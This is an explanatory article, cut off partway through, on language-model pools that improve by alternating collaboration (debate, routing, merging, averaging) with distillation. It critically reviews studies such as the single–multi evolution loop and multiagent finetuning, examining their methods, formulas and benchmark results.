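# Language models that improve one another by alternating collaboration and distillation

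## How models can teach one another in rounds

A language model is a program that continues a text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers improve it through training, in which they feed it examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it gives higher probability to text of that kind. The examples have mostly come from people, but they can also come from other models. In one line of research, they come from a group of models, called a pool, whose members work on questions together. The pool trains in rounds. Each round has a collaboration step, in which the members jointly produce answers, and a distillation step, in which each member learns to reproduce those answers. The changed pool then goes on to further questions in the next round. How far a pool can improve this way when no one outside it supplies the correct answers is an open question.

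Take a school problem with which Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, illustrate their method. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems is that? Three members, m1, m2 and m3, answer separately. m1 treats the number of rubies as unknown, tries out some values and arrives at 225. m2 works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answers 595. m3 gets the same rubies and emeralds, leaves out the diamonds, and answers 420. A program now pastes the other two solutions into each member's prompt and asks for an updated answer. m1 corrects the rubies but subtracts 35 a second time, from the emeralds, and gets 560; m3 adds the diamonds. After one more exchange all three give 595. (The slips of m1 come from the exchange that Du and colleagues print, which has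 two participants. m3 is an addition.)

That ends the collaboration step. In the distillation step, researchers train every member on the question and a worked solution that ends in 595. m2 learns little from this example. If the training works, m1 and m3 become more likely to reach 595, and to solve similar problems, on their own.

The training did not use an answer key, so if the three models had settled on 420, it would have run the same way and made all three more likely to leave out the diamonds.

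### The loop in symbols

Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, give the procedure a compact notation. Let M(t) = {m1(t), …, mn(t)} be the pool at round t, and X a set of questions. A collaboration rule C turns the pool and a question x into a joint answer, C(x | M(t)). Running the rule over all of X gives a data set of questions and joint answers:

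D(t) = {(x, C(x | M(t))) for every x in X}

Each member then trains on that data set,

mi(t+1) = distill(mi(t) | D(t)),

and the updated members form the next pool, M(t+1). After k rounds the loop should have met two aims. The members on their own should do better than they did at the start, M(k) ≻ M(0), and so should the joint system, C(M(k)) ≻ C(M(0)), where ≻ stands for better performance.

The first aim has a practical benefit, because a joint answer requires running several models, whereas a member trained on the pool's answers can run alone.

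Improving each member can make later rounds of collaboration less useful. Suppose a single round turned every member into a perfect copy of the joint system. Each member alone would then match what the whole pool could do before, but a second round might add almost nothing, because the members' answers would differ only by chance variation between samples. Each round relies on diversity, the extent to which members differ in their answers, reasoning and errors, and training every member on the same answers tends to reduce it. To slow this loss, Feng and colleagues also try training each member on a mix of the joint answers, the strongest member's answers and its own.

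### What passes from teacher to student

In the distillation step, the pool is the teacher and each member is a student. The simplest form of teaching uses text. The student receives a question and the teacher's finished answer, and training raises the probability that the student gives that answer. Almost any system can supply the text, including a commercial model that outsiders can use only by sending questions and receiving replies. However, the text shows only the word the teacher produced at each point and omits the other words to which it gave a high probability.

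Probabilities fill that gap. Before each word, a model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explain the value of such numbers with an image classifier. A picture of a BMW has only a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more probable than taking it for a carrot. A student that receives the probabilities learns something about how cars, trucks and vegetables relate, which the bare label "BMW" cannot convey. The informative numbers may be tiny: one handwritten 2 might have a chance of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and for another 2 it might be the other way round. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them during training. A network computes a score z(i) for each option i and converts the scores to probabilities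 by

q(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum over all options j.

Raising the temperature T above its usual value of 1 flattens the distribution, so that the unlikely options count for more.

A teacher can also grade what the student wrote. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that a grade evaluates only the response the student gave, while a probability distribution also scores the alternatives the student did not choose.

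**Supervised distillation** trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) calls this sequence-level distillation and uses "supervised" for matching the teacher's probabilities along a fixed text. In both cases, the student learns to predict each word that follows text it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included, and one early mistake can lead to text unlike anything it was trained on. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from older work on imitation learning, in which a student that errs at a small rate ε on the teacher's texts can accumulate error in proportion to εL² over L steps.

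**On-policy distillation** removes the mismatch by having the student write. The student produces an answer, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next words at every point of that answer, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If m1 writes that the emeralds number 2 × 140 − 35, a competent teacher gives that minus sign a low probability, and the correction lands where the slip occurred. Agarwal and colleagues measure the distance at each point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

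KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)), with the sum over all words w,

where P holds the teacher's probabilities and Q the student's. Training minimises the average of this quantity over the student's own answers. The order of P and Q matters. In the order above, the student pays for neglecting words to which the teacher gives high probability. In the reverse order, KL(Q‖P), it pays for favouring words to which the teacher gives low probability, and it tends to concentrate on the teacher's top choices. Agarwal and colleagues note that this second form can avoid poor text at the expense of variety, which is an awkward price for a pool that depends on its members' differences.

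On-policy distillation is harder for the teacher, which has to continue the student's half-finished work, and that work may already contain an error. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student in that position. The method is also harder to use with a pool of models that debate, because a debate produces a text but no single set of next-word probabilities. It better suits pools that average their predictions or merge their weights. Feng and colleagues used a merged model as the teacher when they tried on-policy distillation.

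**Self-distillation** uses one model in both roles and gives the teacher extra information. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, put an expert's demonstration into the teacher's prompt, show the student only the question, and train the student towards the better-informed copy. They derive that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning, that is, training by reward, with the reward

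r = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for question x, and c is the demonstration. An answer earns reward to the extent that the demonstration makes it more probable. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) puts the same dependence into a simplified mathematical model with a single dial, the context strength κ. At κ = 0 the extra information gives the teacher no advantage at the outset; at κ = 1 it produces the desired behaviour straight away. It therefore matters a good deal where the extra information came from. An expert's demonstration brings in knowledge from outside the pool, whereas a comment by another member does not.

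### Ways to produce a joint answer

The rule C can be almost any procedure that gets one answer from several models. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) sorts these procedures by the access they need to the models. Some require only sending questions and reading replies, while others work with next-word probabilities or weights.

In *debate*, models answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own for as many exchanges as the designer allows. Du and colleagues note that the models aren't guaranteed to agree, and that prompts that make them less likely to change their answers prolong the debate. Because one model's output becomes another's input, errors can spread as well as good ideas.

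In *voting*, each member answers one or more times without discussion, and the most frequent answer is selected. If researchers then train on that answer as though it were correct, it is called a consensus label. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

*Routing* sends each question to the member that seems best suited to it. Feng and colleagues train their router, itself a language model, on records of which member's response scored highest. A cascade is similar, but it starts with one model and passes the question to another if the first output seems too uncertain.

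In *averaging of predictions*, also known as logit fusion, a program averages the members' next-word probabilities, p = (p1 + … + pn)/n, picks a word from p, and repeats this for each word. The members must share a vocabulary. *MoCo* (2026), a collection of collaboration methods, includes a variant that adds weight to the best members' predictions and subtracts those of the worst, which requires first ranking the members on labelled questions.

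*Weight merging* combines the members' internal numbers into one new model, which then answers alone. The members must share an architecture and are usually variants of one base model. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) explains that less closely related models are hard to merge because different networks can arrange and scale their hidden units differently, so the same position in two networks may not correspond.

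### From ensembles to debating models

Combining models and then compressing the combination is an old idea. Rich Caruana and collaborators showed that a single small model can learn what a large ensemble has learned. Hinton and colleagues developed the approach further in 2015, with the average of the ensemble's predictions as one possible target for the student. This is a single round of collaboration and distillation, in which a pool of models collaborates by averaging and one new student learns the result.

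Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, a paper that appeared in its published form in 2018, dropped the separate teacher. Several untrained image classifiers learn side by side, and with K of them, network k minimises

loss(k) = error against the true labels + (1/(K − 1)) Σ KL(p(l)‖p(k)), with the sum over the other networks l.

Zhang and colleagues ask where the additional knowledge comes from and why the networks don't just reinforce one another's errors. They reply that the true labels mainly direct each network, so the group cannot drift arbitrarily far. The additional knowledge comes from the networks' estimates of which wrong classes are the next most likely. These estimates differ because the networks start from different random weights, and pooling them gives each network more information than the label contains. Zhang and colleagues also concede that training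 the networks to mimic one another makes them more alike.

Anil and colleagues applied much the same scheme to very large training runs and called it codistillation. Each copy of a model learns to match the average prediction of the others. They add this matching term to the training objective only after an initial period of ordinary training, partly to keep the copies different for longer. They also let each copy learn from outdated versions of its peers, which brings the scheme close to separate rounds. Here too, the objective includes the true labels, which for a language model are the actual next words of the training text.

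In 2023, Du and colleagues' debate method provided a collaboration step for large language models without labels or training. But they remark that debates could also generate training data, "effectively creating a model self-improvement loop".

### Iterated distillation and amplification

By then, the full alternation had appeared in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification to resolve a dilemma. A system that imitates a person stays close to that person's intentions but also shares that person's limits. Training a system to maximise a measured reward can take it beyond those limits, but the reward only approximates what people want, and a powerful system may maximise it in ways that defeat its purpose.

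Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the procedure for question answering. A human expert H receives a hard question, puts subquestions to several copies of the current model X, and combines the subanswers into an answer. H and the copies together form a system called Amplify(H, X). X is trained to predict this system's answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved X. At first X answers at random and gives H no useful help, so X can learn only the simple answers that H finds alone. Once X can supply those answers, H can break up slightly harder questions, X learns the new answers, and so on. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the imitative version as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human answering with access to M.

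The outcome is aligned only if neither half of the cycle introduces aims that H does not share. It is capable only if several coordinated copies solve problems better than one copy does; otherwise X gains nothing from being trained on the output of Amplify(H, X). This second condition also applies to a pool without a human, with C(M(t)) in place of Amplify(H, X).

Christiano and colleagues include a human, H, because they assume there is no external measure of a good answer. The goal is instead implicit in how H coordinates the copies of the model, which Christiano and Amodei, presenting the work for OpenAI, describe as indirect supervision. If a vote or a fixed prompt replaces H, the standard for a good answer becomes whatever the vote or prompt favours. The 2018 experiments used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human on five toy tasks, so they could not test whether people can break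 up real problems.

### What still comes in from outside

An outside signal is any information on quality that does not come from the pool. It can enter a loop at several points.

- **The choice of questions.** Someone picks X, and the pick conveys which subjects matter and how hard the problems should be. If the questions come from a benchmark, it also guarantees that each has a definite answer. Christiano and colleagues stress that the mix of questions determines how a model allocates its capacity, and that it has to cover the subquestions too.
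- **Answer keys.** They may stand openly in the training objective, as in mutual learning. They may also enter less visibly, through the scores from which a router learns or a worked solution in a self-distillation prompt.
- **Tests.** A computer can run a program that a member wrote and return the error message or the failed test. Song and Zheng describe methods that place such feedback in the teacher's prompt, so that the teacher re-evaluates the student's original words in the light of what they led to.
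- **Reward models.** These are separate networks that score answers, often after training on human preferences. Agarwal and colleagues combine a reward with distillation by maximising (1 − α) × reward − α × divergence from the teacher, where α = 1 leaves pure distillation. The two parts can conflict, since a teacher may give high probability to the very words that lead to a wrong answer.
- **Selection on labelled data.** Researchers can test each version of a pool on labelled questions and keep the best. Feng and colleagues do so over three rounds, and they also use held-out questions to choose the member that writes up the result of a debate. One merging method in *MoCo* adds a model to the mixture only if the score on such questions rises.

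"Without external supervision" is therefore a matter of degree. The answer key to 1,000 questions with four options each holds up to 2,000 bits of information, while the choice of the best among four versions of a pool holds at most two. Those two bits can still change what a study reports. If a pool improves for two rounds and deteriorates in the third, selection returns the version from round two, and the headline result does not show the deterioration. Readers need the scores of the discarded versions to tell whether a loop would end in collapse (a lasting loss of quality or range from repeated training on generated text).

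In the strictest form of the loop, the models would write their own questions and decide the answers by a simple vote, without using any scores. The researchers would fix the number of rounds in advance and keep the last version regardless of its quality. Such a loop would receive no new information about quality after the first round begins, but the models would still start from weights shaped by training on human text, and often by human feedback as well. Du and colleagues suspect that their models may adopt one another's answers so readily because of such feedback.

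## Experiments that train every member on the pool's joint answers

Feng and colleagues tested their procedure, the single–multi evolution loop, on small open models. They report that after at most three rounds the members had improved by 8.0% on average and the joint systems by 14.9%, with gains in 91.9% of the settings they tried. In many cases the members scored well above the joint system whose answers they had learned to reproduce, and it isn't obvious where the extra ability came from.

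### Pools, methods and tasks

The main experiments use two pools of three models each. The models in Pool 1 are specialists. Each is a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general assistant model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights, that was trained further on a different part of Tulu 3, a public collection of example conversations. Pool 2 combines models from different developers: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a 7B model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1. Feng and colleagues also ran smaller tests on two other pools, one with the official general, mathematical and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and one with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

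The experiments on pool 1 used four collaboration methods: routing, debate, averaging of predictions and merging. The router was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, and the debates ran for three exchanges. The merging method, DARE-TIES, randomly drops part of the changes that specialist training made to each model's weights. Where the remaining changes would move a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only those in the prevailing direction. Averaging and merging need closely related models, so the experiments on pool 2 used only routing and debate. Side experiments added three more methods: LLM Blender, which ranks the members' answers and fuses the top three; graph routing, in which a neural network uses a graph of tasks, questions and models to choose the member; and multiagent finetuning, a trained version of debate.

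Most of the experiments use either supervised distillation or the mixed training meant to protect diversity, which Feng and colleagues call multi-student distillation. The mixed training combines the joint answers, the strongest member's answers and the member's own answers in equal parts. The member's own answers should preserve its speciality. The strongest member's answers are included because a joint system may be so far ahead of a weak member that the member learns little from the joint answers, and a fellow member is an easier target. In the gem problem, m1 would train on the joint solution with 595, on m2's solution with 595, and on its own first solution with 225. The method therefore also trains members on their own mistakes, because nothing in the mixture filters them out.

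The 15 tasks cover exam questions (AGIEval, ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Redux), reasoning and mathematics (BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond, TableMWP, TheoremQA), factual and cultural knowledge (WikiDYK, PopQA, BLEND), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), scientific texts (SciRIFF) and open requests (Human Interest). The tests use 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, but only 99 from GPQA Diamond, so a single question changes the GPQA Diamond score by about one percentage point.

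The loop was limited to three rounds because of the compute it required. The reported test scores come from the version that did best on a separate, labelled development set.

### How large the gains are

The percentages are relative to the starting score. On the 14 tasks scored from 0 to 100, the unweighted average rise in the main results is about 3.6 points for members and 5.7 points for joint systems. The difference between relative gains and point gains matters most where scores are low. On WikiDYK, a test of factual recall, members of pool 1 went from 4.43 to 5.60 with the router as teacher, which is a relative gain of 26% but about one more correct answer in a hundred. Low starting scores are therefore a reason for caution about the average gain of 12.67% that Feng and colleagues report for knowledge tasks. That gain is higher than the one for exam questions (7.52%) but lower than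 the one for reasoning (16.84%).

The statistical support is also weaker than the averages suggest. For every dataset in each pool, Feng and colleagues found at least one combination of methods with a significant gain. But Pool 1 offers eight combinations per dataset, and the best of eight is more likely to reach significance than one combination chosen in advance.

They rank the collaboration methods by average score in pool 1, with routing first (53.39), then merging (52.72), debate (50.29) and averaging of predictions (42.86). They explain this order by saying that choosing the best answer, or combining weights, makes a stronger teacher. The order holds for the joint systems but largely disappears among the members, as the following averages over the same 14 tasks show. These averages combine supervised and multi-student distillation, and the members' average before training was 51.5.

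| Collaboration method in pool 1 | Joint system before | Members after | Joint system after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 51.0 | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| Merging | 52.0 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| Debate | 47.6 | 56.6 | 55.6 |
| Averaging of predictions | 43.6 | 53.1 | 45.6 |

Members gained as much from debate as from routing, although the debating pool started almost four points below its average member. Only averaging predictions clearly lagged behind the other methods. Averaging also did poorly without rounds of distillation. In the comparison in *MoCo*, which also includes a pool of three specialised models, it scored 0.450, against 0.549 for the best single member and 0.595 for DARE-TIES merging.

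The first column of the table is more troubling for the loop's rationale, which depends on the joint answers being better than the members' own. In pool 1, before any training, no method beat the average member by more than half a point, and two were clearly worse.

For the two methods that both pools can use, Feng and colleagues found larger gains in the specialised pool (19.62%) than in the general one (10.03%). They attribute this to complementary strengths. *MoCo* offers some independent support for the value of diversity. It tested pools of eight models, made up of eight copies of one model, four copies each of two, two copies each of four, or eight different models. Performance rose with the number of different models. But the two pools in the loop experiment differ in more than diversity. The specialists share a parent model and have all recently been trained further, and both facts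 could affect how much they can gain.

If diversity drives the gains, the multi-student mixture should help by preserving it. Feng and colleagues report that it beats supervised distillation by 4.67% on average, but it has no such lead in unweighted averages over the 14 tasks and both pools. Members averaged 52.9 after supervised distillation and 53.0 after multi-student distillation, while joint systems averaged 54.4 and 53.9, respectively. The advantage evidently depends on how the tasks are weighted. The specialists' scores also converged. On TruthfulQA, the standard deviation among the three members of pool 1 fell from 5.49 points to about one point or less after either kind of distillation. On BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 7.13 to less than 1.5. Members with equal scores may still give different answers, since two can each get 80% right and fail on different questions. Comparing their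 errors question by question would show how much diversity survived.

On-policy distillation did better than supervised and multi-student distillation in a test on four tasks with the merged model as teacher. On MMLU-Redux, members scored 69.63 with supervised, 71.67 with multi-student and 73.17 with on-policy distillation. Feng and colleagues put the advantage at up to 5.2%, which matches the joint system's relative gain on TheoremQA, from 33.50 with multi-student distillation to 35.25 with on-policy distillation, or seven more correct answers out of 400. The three extra collaboration methods also produced gains, but some were tiny. LLM Blender's rise on TableMWP from 78.40 to 80.00 amounts to two questions out of 125.

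The pool with three sizes of Qwen2.5 improved by an average of 6.44% on BLEND, a test of everyday knowledge about different cultures. When a model with 1.5 billion weights learns from a pool that includes a model with 7 billion, it gets much of the benefit of ordinary distillation from a larger model. The average is therefore only weak evidence that such a pool can improve its strongest member.

For that question the best member's own score is more informative, and Feng and colleagues report it on three tasks for pool 2, trained with debate and multi-student distillation. The best member's score rose from 81.69 to 84.26 on MATH, from 30.30 to 32.32 on GPQA Diamond and from 32.75 to 35.00 on TheoremQA. These are gains of 2.0 to 2.6 points, though the gain on GPQA Diamond amounts to two questions. The best member beat the debating pool on all three tasks before training and on two of them after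 it, so anyone who knew which member was best would usually have done better to ask that member alone.

### Problems that nobody could solve at first

Feng and colleagues also claim, more ambitiously, that the loop produces new ability. They sort the test problems by whether any member can solve them alone and whether the joint system can. Over the rounds, the group that neither could solve shrank, and the group that only the joint system could solve grew. They report that the loop helps solve an average of 66.5% of the exam and reasoning problems that the initial models and systems struggled with.

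That number needs a baseline. The models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt will solve some failed problems even without training in between. Suppose three members and the joint system all guess blindly and independently on a question with four options. The chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. This isn't an estimate of what happened, because real models don't guess blindly or err independently, and many of the tasks aren't multiple choice, but it shows that a large recovery rate can arise without any learning. The natural baseline would be the untrained pool's recovery rate on a second attempt at the same problems.

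*MoCo* reports that joint systems of untrained models solved on average 18.5% of the problems that none of their members had solved alone, and calls this collaborative emergence. The same caution applies to this finding, since a blind guess on a question with four options succeeds 25% of the time.

### Members that outscore their teachers

On GSM8K, the members of pool 1 averaged 82.40 before training, and the router built from them scored lower, at 79.64. Members that trained on the router's answers still reached 90.37. Merging showed the same pattern on MATH, where the members started at 77.41, the merged model scored 71.40, and the members finished at 81.90.

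Other cases show the same pattern. For supervised distillation in pool 1, the next table lists each joint system's score at the start and the members' average score at the end.

| Teacher | GSM8K | MATH | BLEND | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members before training | 82.40 | 77.41 | 72.23 | 56.83 |
| Routing | 79.64 → 90.37 | 74.93 → 81.76 | 70.70 → 78.83 | 54.46 → 67.37 |
| Debate | 76.50 → 90.70 | 81.28 → 81.97 | 67.10 → 78.97 | 45.06 → 67.04 |
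| Merging | 83.90 → 90.70 | 71.40 → 81.90 | 73.00 → 78.80 | 51.28 → 67.21 |
| Averaging of predictions | 55.70 → 68.13 | 68.05 → 71.61 | 61.60 → 79.07 | 51.70 → 67.86 |

On BLEND and TruthfulQA, the members score almost exactly the same whichever system taught them, although the teachers' own scores differ by more than nine points. On GSM8K and MATH, this holds for three of the four teachers.

Improvement in the joint system after the first round is not enough to explain the members' gains, even though it means the starting scores understate the quality of later answers. Routing did improve, ending at 89.90 on GSM8K, but the router only passes on what members write. It could not approach 90 until the members had improved, so something in the first round must have improved them. Debate is even clearer evidence, because the retained debating pool scored 85.00 on GSM8K after training, still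 almost six points below the members that had learned from it.

Pool 2 shows the opposite pattern. The debating pool started ahead of its members, averaging 51.0 to their 45.1 over the 14 tasks, but the members rose only to 47.4. On BIG-Bench Hard, the debate scored 60.40 and the members 32.40, and supervised distillation raised the members to 34.63, closing about two points of a 28-point gap. The size of the pool's lead is thus a poor predictor of how much its members gain, which is odd if they gain by absorbing the strengths of the collaboration.

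Of several other possible mechanisms, the one most favourable to the loop is that a student can outperform a teacher whose errors are scattered. If the teacher's correct solutions all follow one method and its wrong ones each fail differently, the student learns the method more easily than the errors. This may well explain part of the rise, but it would work just as well for a member that trained on its own answers.

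Practice may also explain why the members improve. Feng and colleagues list only a development split and a test split for each dataset, so the members probably train on development questions that closely resemble the test questions. Even mediocre answers to those questions could teach a member what kind of task to expect and how to lay out a solution.

Answer format could matter too. An automatic grader has to find the final answer in the text, and the experiments by default cut off responses after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that learns to state its answer in the expected form, or to finish within the limit, scores higher without becoming better at mathematics. The results on Human Interest hint at a similar effect. *MoCo*, whose software Feng and colleagues use, scores these open requests with a reward model, on a scale that can go below zero. The merged model initially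 scored 0.03. Members that trained on merged answers went from 1.80 to 15.15, and members trained through routing or debate reached almost the same level. Such a large gain after imitating low-scoring answers suggests a broad change in how the members respond, perhaps in length or completeness, more than the transfer of any particular skill. In pool 2, scores on the same task rose only from 2.09 to at most 2.80.

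The specialists in pool 1 were made by training a capable general model on narrow tasks, which can damage abilities the model already had. Another round of training on broad tasks, with answers from almost any source, might be enough to restore them. That would explain the large gains in pool 1, the similar end points and the small gains in pool 2. Comparing the trained models with the untouched Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each task would show how much of the rise is recovery.

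Selecting the best round is the least likely explanation. If a version scores well on development questions by chance, that luck doesn't carry over to test questions, so selection cannot produce an eight-point gain on GSM8K unless some version really was better. Selection could still have hidden a decline in later rounds.

It would also be wrong to conclude that the teacher's answers make no difference. With averaging of predictions as the teacher, members fell from 82.40 to 68.13 on GSM8K, and with multi-student distillation they fell from 77.41 to 61.96 on MATH. A bad enough teacher does harm, then, and selection did not prevent it. (The starting models were evidently not among the versions to choose from, or they would have won.)

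A simple experiment could separate the effect of collaboration from all these alternatives. Multi-student distillation already trains each member partly on its own answers, so the experiment would only need to change the mixture from 1:1:1 to 0:0:1 and keep the questions, the number of training texts, the rounds and the selection the same. If the specialists still reached 90 on GSM8K, collaboration would have contributed nothing there. Feng and colleagues do not run this control. They compare the loop with debate, multiagent finetuning and Sparta alignment, a method based on peer judging, and find that it outperforms them by 7.7% on average on three datasets. All three methods also use several models, so the comparison ranks ways of combining models without testing whether combining them was necessary.

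### Where outside signals enter

The collaboration methods differ in how much they depend on information from outside the pool, and routing depends on it most. Feng and colleagues train the router using a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which selects the best of the members' answers. The router learns from these selections, so every joint answer reflects the reward model's standard of quality.

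Debate needs less outside help. Only the members take part in the exchanges, but labelled questions are used to choose which member writes the final answer. The others train on that answer, so the choice affects everything they learn. Multi-student distillation also requires knowing which member is the strongest.

Merging and averaging of predictions give every member the same weight and need no scores to produce an answer, so the only outside information they use is the benchmark questions and the choice of the best round. Merging with supervised distillation therefore comes closest in this experiment to a pool that improves without outside help. Its members rose from 51.5 to 55.6 on average, which is fairly good evidence that models can get better at a set of tasks without training on correct answers or on anyone's ratings. It is weak evidence that they improved by learning from one another,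 because the merged model began only half a point ahead of its members.

Other work on distilling debates adds much more outside information to the training text. *AgentArk* (2026) keeps only debaters that reached the known correct answer. A more capable model then extracts up to three different lines of reasoning from each debate, and a single student trains on those. Gains from this procedure show that debates contain useful reasoning once the results have been checked against known answers, but not that a pool can improve by training on its own unchecked conclusions.

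These scores are the loop's only check on its members' honesty and quality. Feng and colleagues advise caution in choosing members, since one might be compromised.

### Controls in later experiments

Follow-ups from 2026 change the method instead of repeating the experiment. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) train pools of four to nine models for eight rounds, using peers' verdicts on the answers as the training signal. They compare their method with multiagent finetuning and Sparta alignment but not with the single–multi loop, so the September 2026 study neither confirms nor corrects the earlier gains.

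*MAD-OPD* (2026) combines debate with on-policy distillation, and its baselines separate two effects that the loop combines: having a second model and having the models discuss their answers. Two teachers respond separately to the question and the student's unfinished answer, then each revises after reading the other's response and stated confidence. One baseline averages the same two teachers' word-by-word probabilities without discussion, and another uses only the stronger teacher. Any gain over the averaging baseline would come from the debate, and any gain of averaging over the single teacher would come from having a second model. However, the method trains only a separate student, and the teachers do not learn.

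The control closest to the missing one comes from an experiment with copies of a single model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) use Qwen3.6-27B for long research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, such as testing a trading strategy and writing a report on it. One copy acts as coordinator and assigns parts of the task to other copies. A written plan sets their roles, their working order and what each must report. The model then compares the result with the best one so far, gives feedback and proposes a better plan. This cycle repeats several times.

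For the distillation step, the copies carry out the best plan 18 times on each of eight tasks. The model judges the results in pairs, and up to 15 of the highest-ranked runs per task become training text. Lee and colleagues remove the plan from the prompt, so the model has to learn to organise the work without being told how. The improved model then starts a second round. The training uses no answer key or outside judge. GPT-5.5 writes the tasks, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the finished work only to measure progress.

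On three tasks that the model had not trained on, these judges preferred its work after one round of training to the original model's in 53.9% of their verdicts, and its work after two rounds in 69.9%. The second round helped more than the first. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had become a better judge and planner by then, and its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%. Gains on other benchmarks were uneven. The model's score rose from 28.8 to 31.7 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific papers, but fell from 37.3 to 35.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. That drop was about the size of the variation between trials.

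Lee and colleagues also trained a student on runs in which one copy did the whole task alone. It received about 1.4 times as much training text as the student trained on coordinated runs, but won 64.0% of its comparisons with the original model, against 68.3% for the other student after one round. (The 68.3% is far above the 53.9% for once-trained models on unseen tasks, so the two figures must come from different sets of comparisons.) Since 50% means no change, the student trained on solo runs gained 14.0 points and the one trained on coordinated runs gained 18.3. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore did not require collaboration. The remaining quarter probably underestimates the benefit of collaboration, because the student trained on solo runs had more text to learn from.

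That proportion may not hold for the single–multi loop. Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so a mixed pool could have more to gain from working together. Feng and colleagues' specialists may also have had more to gain from training of any kind.

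## Experiments with separate roles, peer judging and peer feedback

Training every model in a pool on the joint answers, as Feng and colleagues do in the single–multi evolution loop, tends to make the models alike. Several research groups have therefore given each model something different to learn from, such as its own successful answers, a separate role or a peer's comments. If continued improvement depends on diversity, these pools should still be improving after a uniformly trained pool has stopped.

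### Separate data for generators and critics

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this idea most directly in *MULTIAGENT FINETUNING*. They made six copies of one base model, three as generators and three as critics. The generators answered each question separately. Each critic then read a summary of the other answers and wrote a revised one, and the most frequent final answer became the consensus label.

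Each model trains on its own data set from these debates. A generator trains only on its own first answers that match the consensus label. A critic trains on the full sequence of answers from its position in the debate, provided that the last one matches the label. A fixed share w of these sequences are corrections, in which the first answer did not match the label. In the remaining share, 1 − w, the answers matched throughout.

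In the gem problem, m1 changed its answer from 225 to 560 to 595, m2 kept 595, and m3 changed from 420 to 595. The generator in m2's seat trains on its first solution, and the other two generators get no training data from this question. The critics in the seats of m1 and m3 each train on a correction, and the critic in m2's seat trains on an answer that stayed the same. No model learns to reproduce a solution from another seat. Which text counts as good still depends on the consensus label, even if that label is wrong.

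Subramaniam and colleagues ran five rounds with two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-3 (4 billion weights) and Mistral 7B, on the three easiest of the five levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. They trained on 500 questions without their answers and tested on 500 others.

| Percentage correct on MATH | Phi-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model alone | 45.6 | 16.6 |
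| Three untrained copies in debate | 53.4 | 18.2 |
| Separate generators and critics, after one round | 58.8 | 22.5 |
| Separate generators and critics, after five rounds | 66.0 | 28.2 |

The single-model version used the same debates but trained one model on all the answers that matched the consensus label. Copies of that model then took every place in the debate. Its score peaked after one round and fell from then on, while the pool with separate roles scored higher in round five than in any earlier round.

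With 500 test problems, each of these scores has a standard error of about two points. If the scores came from independent samples, the gain from the first round to the fifth would be about 2.3 times its standard error for Phi-3 and 2.1 times for Mistral. The real uncertainty may be smaller because every round was tested on the same problems, but these standard errors also leave out variation between training runs. The first round added 5.4 points to the untrained debate's score for Phi-3 and 4.3 for Mistral. Later rounds added an average of 1.8 and 1.4 points each, too little to distinguish any single round's gain from noise. There is therefore fair evidence that the pool kept improving after the first round, but more slowly.

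All of these scores are for the pool of models debating together. The closest available scores for a trained model answering alone come from the single-model version. After one round, it scored 50.2 on MATH with Phi-3 as the base, up from 45.6, and 17.2 with Mistral, up from 16.6. Most of the improvement from debate thus did not carry over to a model answering alone.

### Which part of the separation helps

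Subramaniam and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, after a single round of training and on two further base models. These are the results on MATH:

| Version after one round | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.6 | 58.8 | 22.5 | 57.4 |
| No summaries of the other answers | 51.7 | 55.0 | 20.2 | 51.6 |
| Separate generators, no trained critics | 50.8 | 56.6 | 19.0 | 50.5 |
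| One trained model in every seat | 56.8 | 56.8 | 19.2 | 52.4 |

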